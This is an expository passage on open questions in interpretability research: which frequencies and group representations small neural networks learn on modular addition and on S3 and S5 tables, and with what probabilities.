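In a network with a shared table, starting weights less reliably predict which frequencies survive. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, frequencies that started stronger survived more often, but the same starting table could lead to different survivors. Whether a frequency survives also depends on the neurons that read from the table and on the other frequencies.

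### The open question about probabilities

In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of AI problems for mathematicians, Levine (2026) asks which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data. As Memana describes it, Levine's broader problem for finite groups is to determine which irreducible representations a network learns, and with what probabilities. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote a draft research agenda on this question in July 2026.

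For addition modulo a prime p, suppose a neuron starts with independent random weights and settles on a single frequency. By symmetry, the probability that it settles on any particular frequency is 2/(p−1). Symmetry doesn't determine how likely the neuron is to settle on a single frequency in the first place. A theorem by He and colleagues gives a probability of 1 for squared neurons with small starting weights, under the simplified equations. For a single ReLU neuron, Memana's counterexample shows that the probability is less than 1 but doesn't give its value. Levine's collection of problems includes a quantitative follow-up on what happens to such a neuron.

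Symmetry also doesn't determine how the frequencies of different neurons depend on one another. If they are independent, we can calculate the probability of any set of frequencies in a one-layer network. They clearly aren't independent when the neurons share a table, and nobody has derived the probability that a transformer learns five frequencies rather than four or six, or one family of five rather than another.

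For other groups, even the probabilities for a single neuron are harder to find. In S3, for example, a neuron can settle on the one-dimensional sign representation or the two-dimensional standard one. No relabelling can turn one into the other, so they need not be equally likely. Four directions in weight space belong to the standard representation and only one to the sign representation, so a random weight vector usually starts with more strength in the standard one. But a neuron of fixed length can reach a higher average score with the sign representation. The probability of each depends on how these two effects balance during training.

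Memana expects that a ReLU counterexample like the one for modular addition also exists for S3. If so, the probabilities of the two representations would again add up to less than 1.

Some pairs of representations are equally likely to be learned. The two 3-dimensional representations of A5 are one such pair, because a relabelling of the group exchanges them. The equations for squared neurons early in training imply that there are others. When the network trains on the full table, the product of coefficients that drives a neuron's growth depends only on the representation's dimension and on whether its matrices can be real. For S5, the standard representation and its product with the sign representation are both real and 4-dimensional, so squared neurons with small random starting weights should learn them equally often.

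Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation more often than the product, although the product allows a larger margin. The early equations predict a tie, so they don't explain this either. Neither theory applies directly, because the networks used ReLU and trained on only part of the table. Training wide networks with squared activations on the full S5 table, from small random weights and without a margin penalty, would test the predicted tie. Switching the activation to ReLU and then removing part of the table would show which change favours the standard representation.
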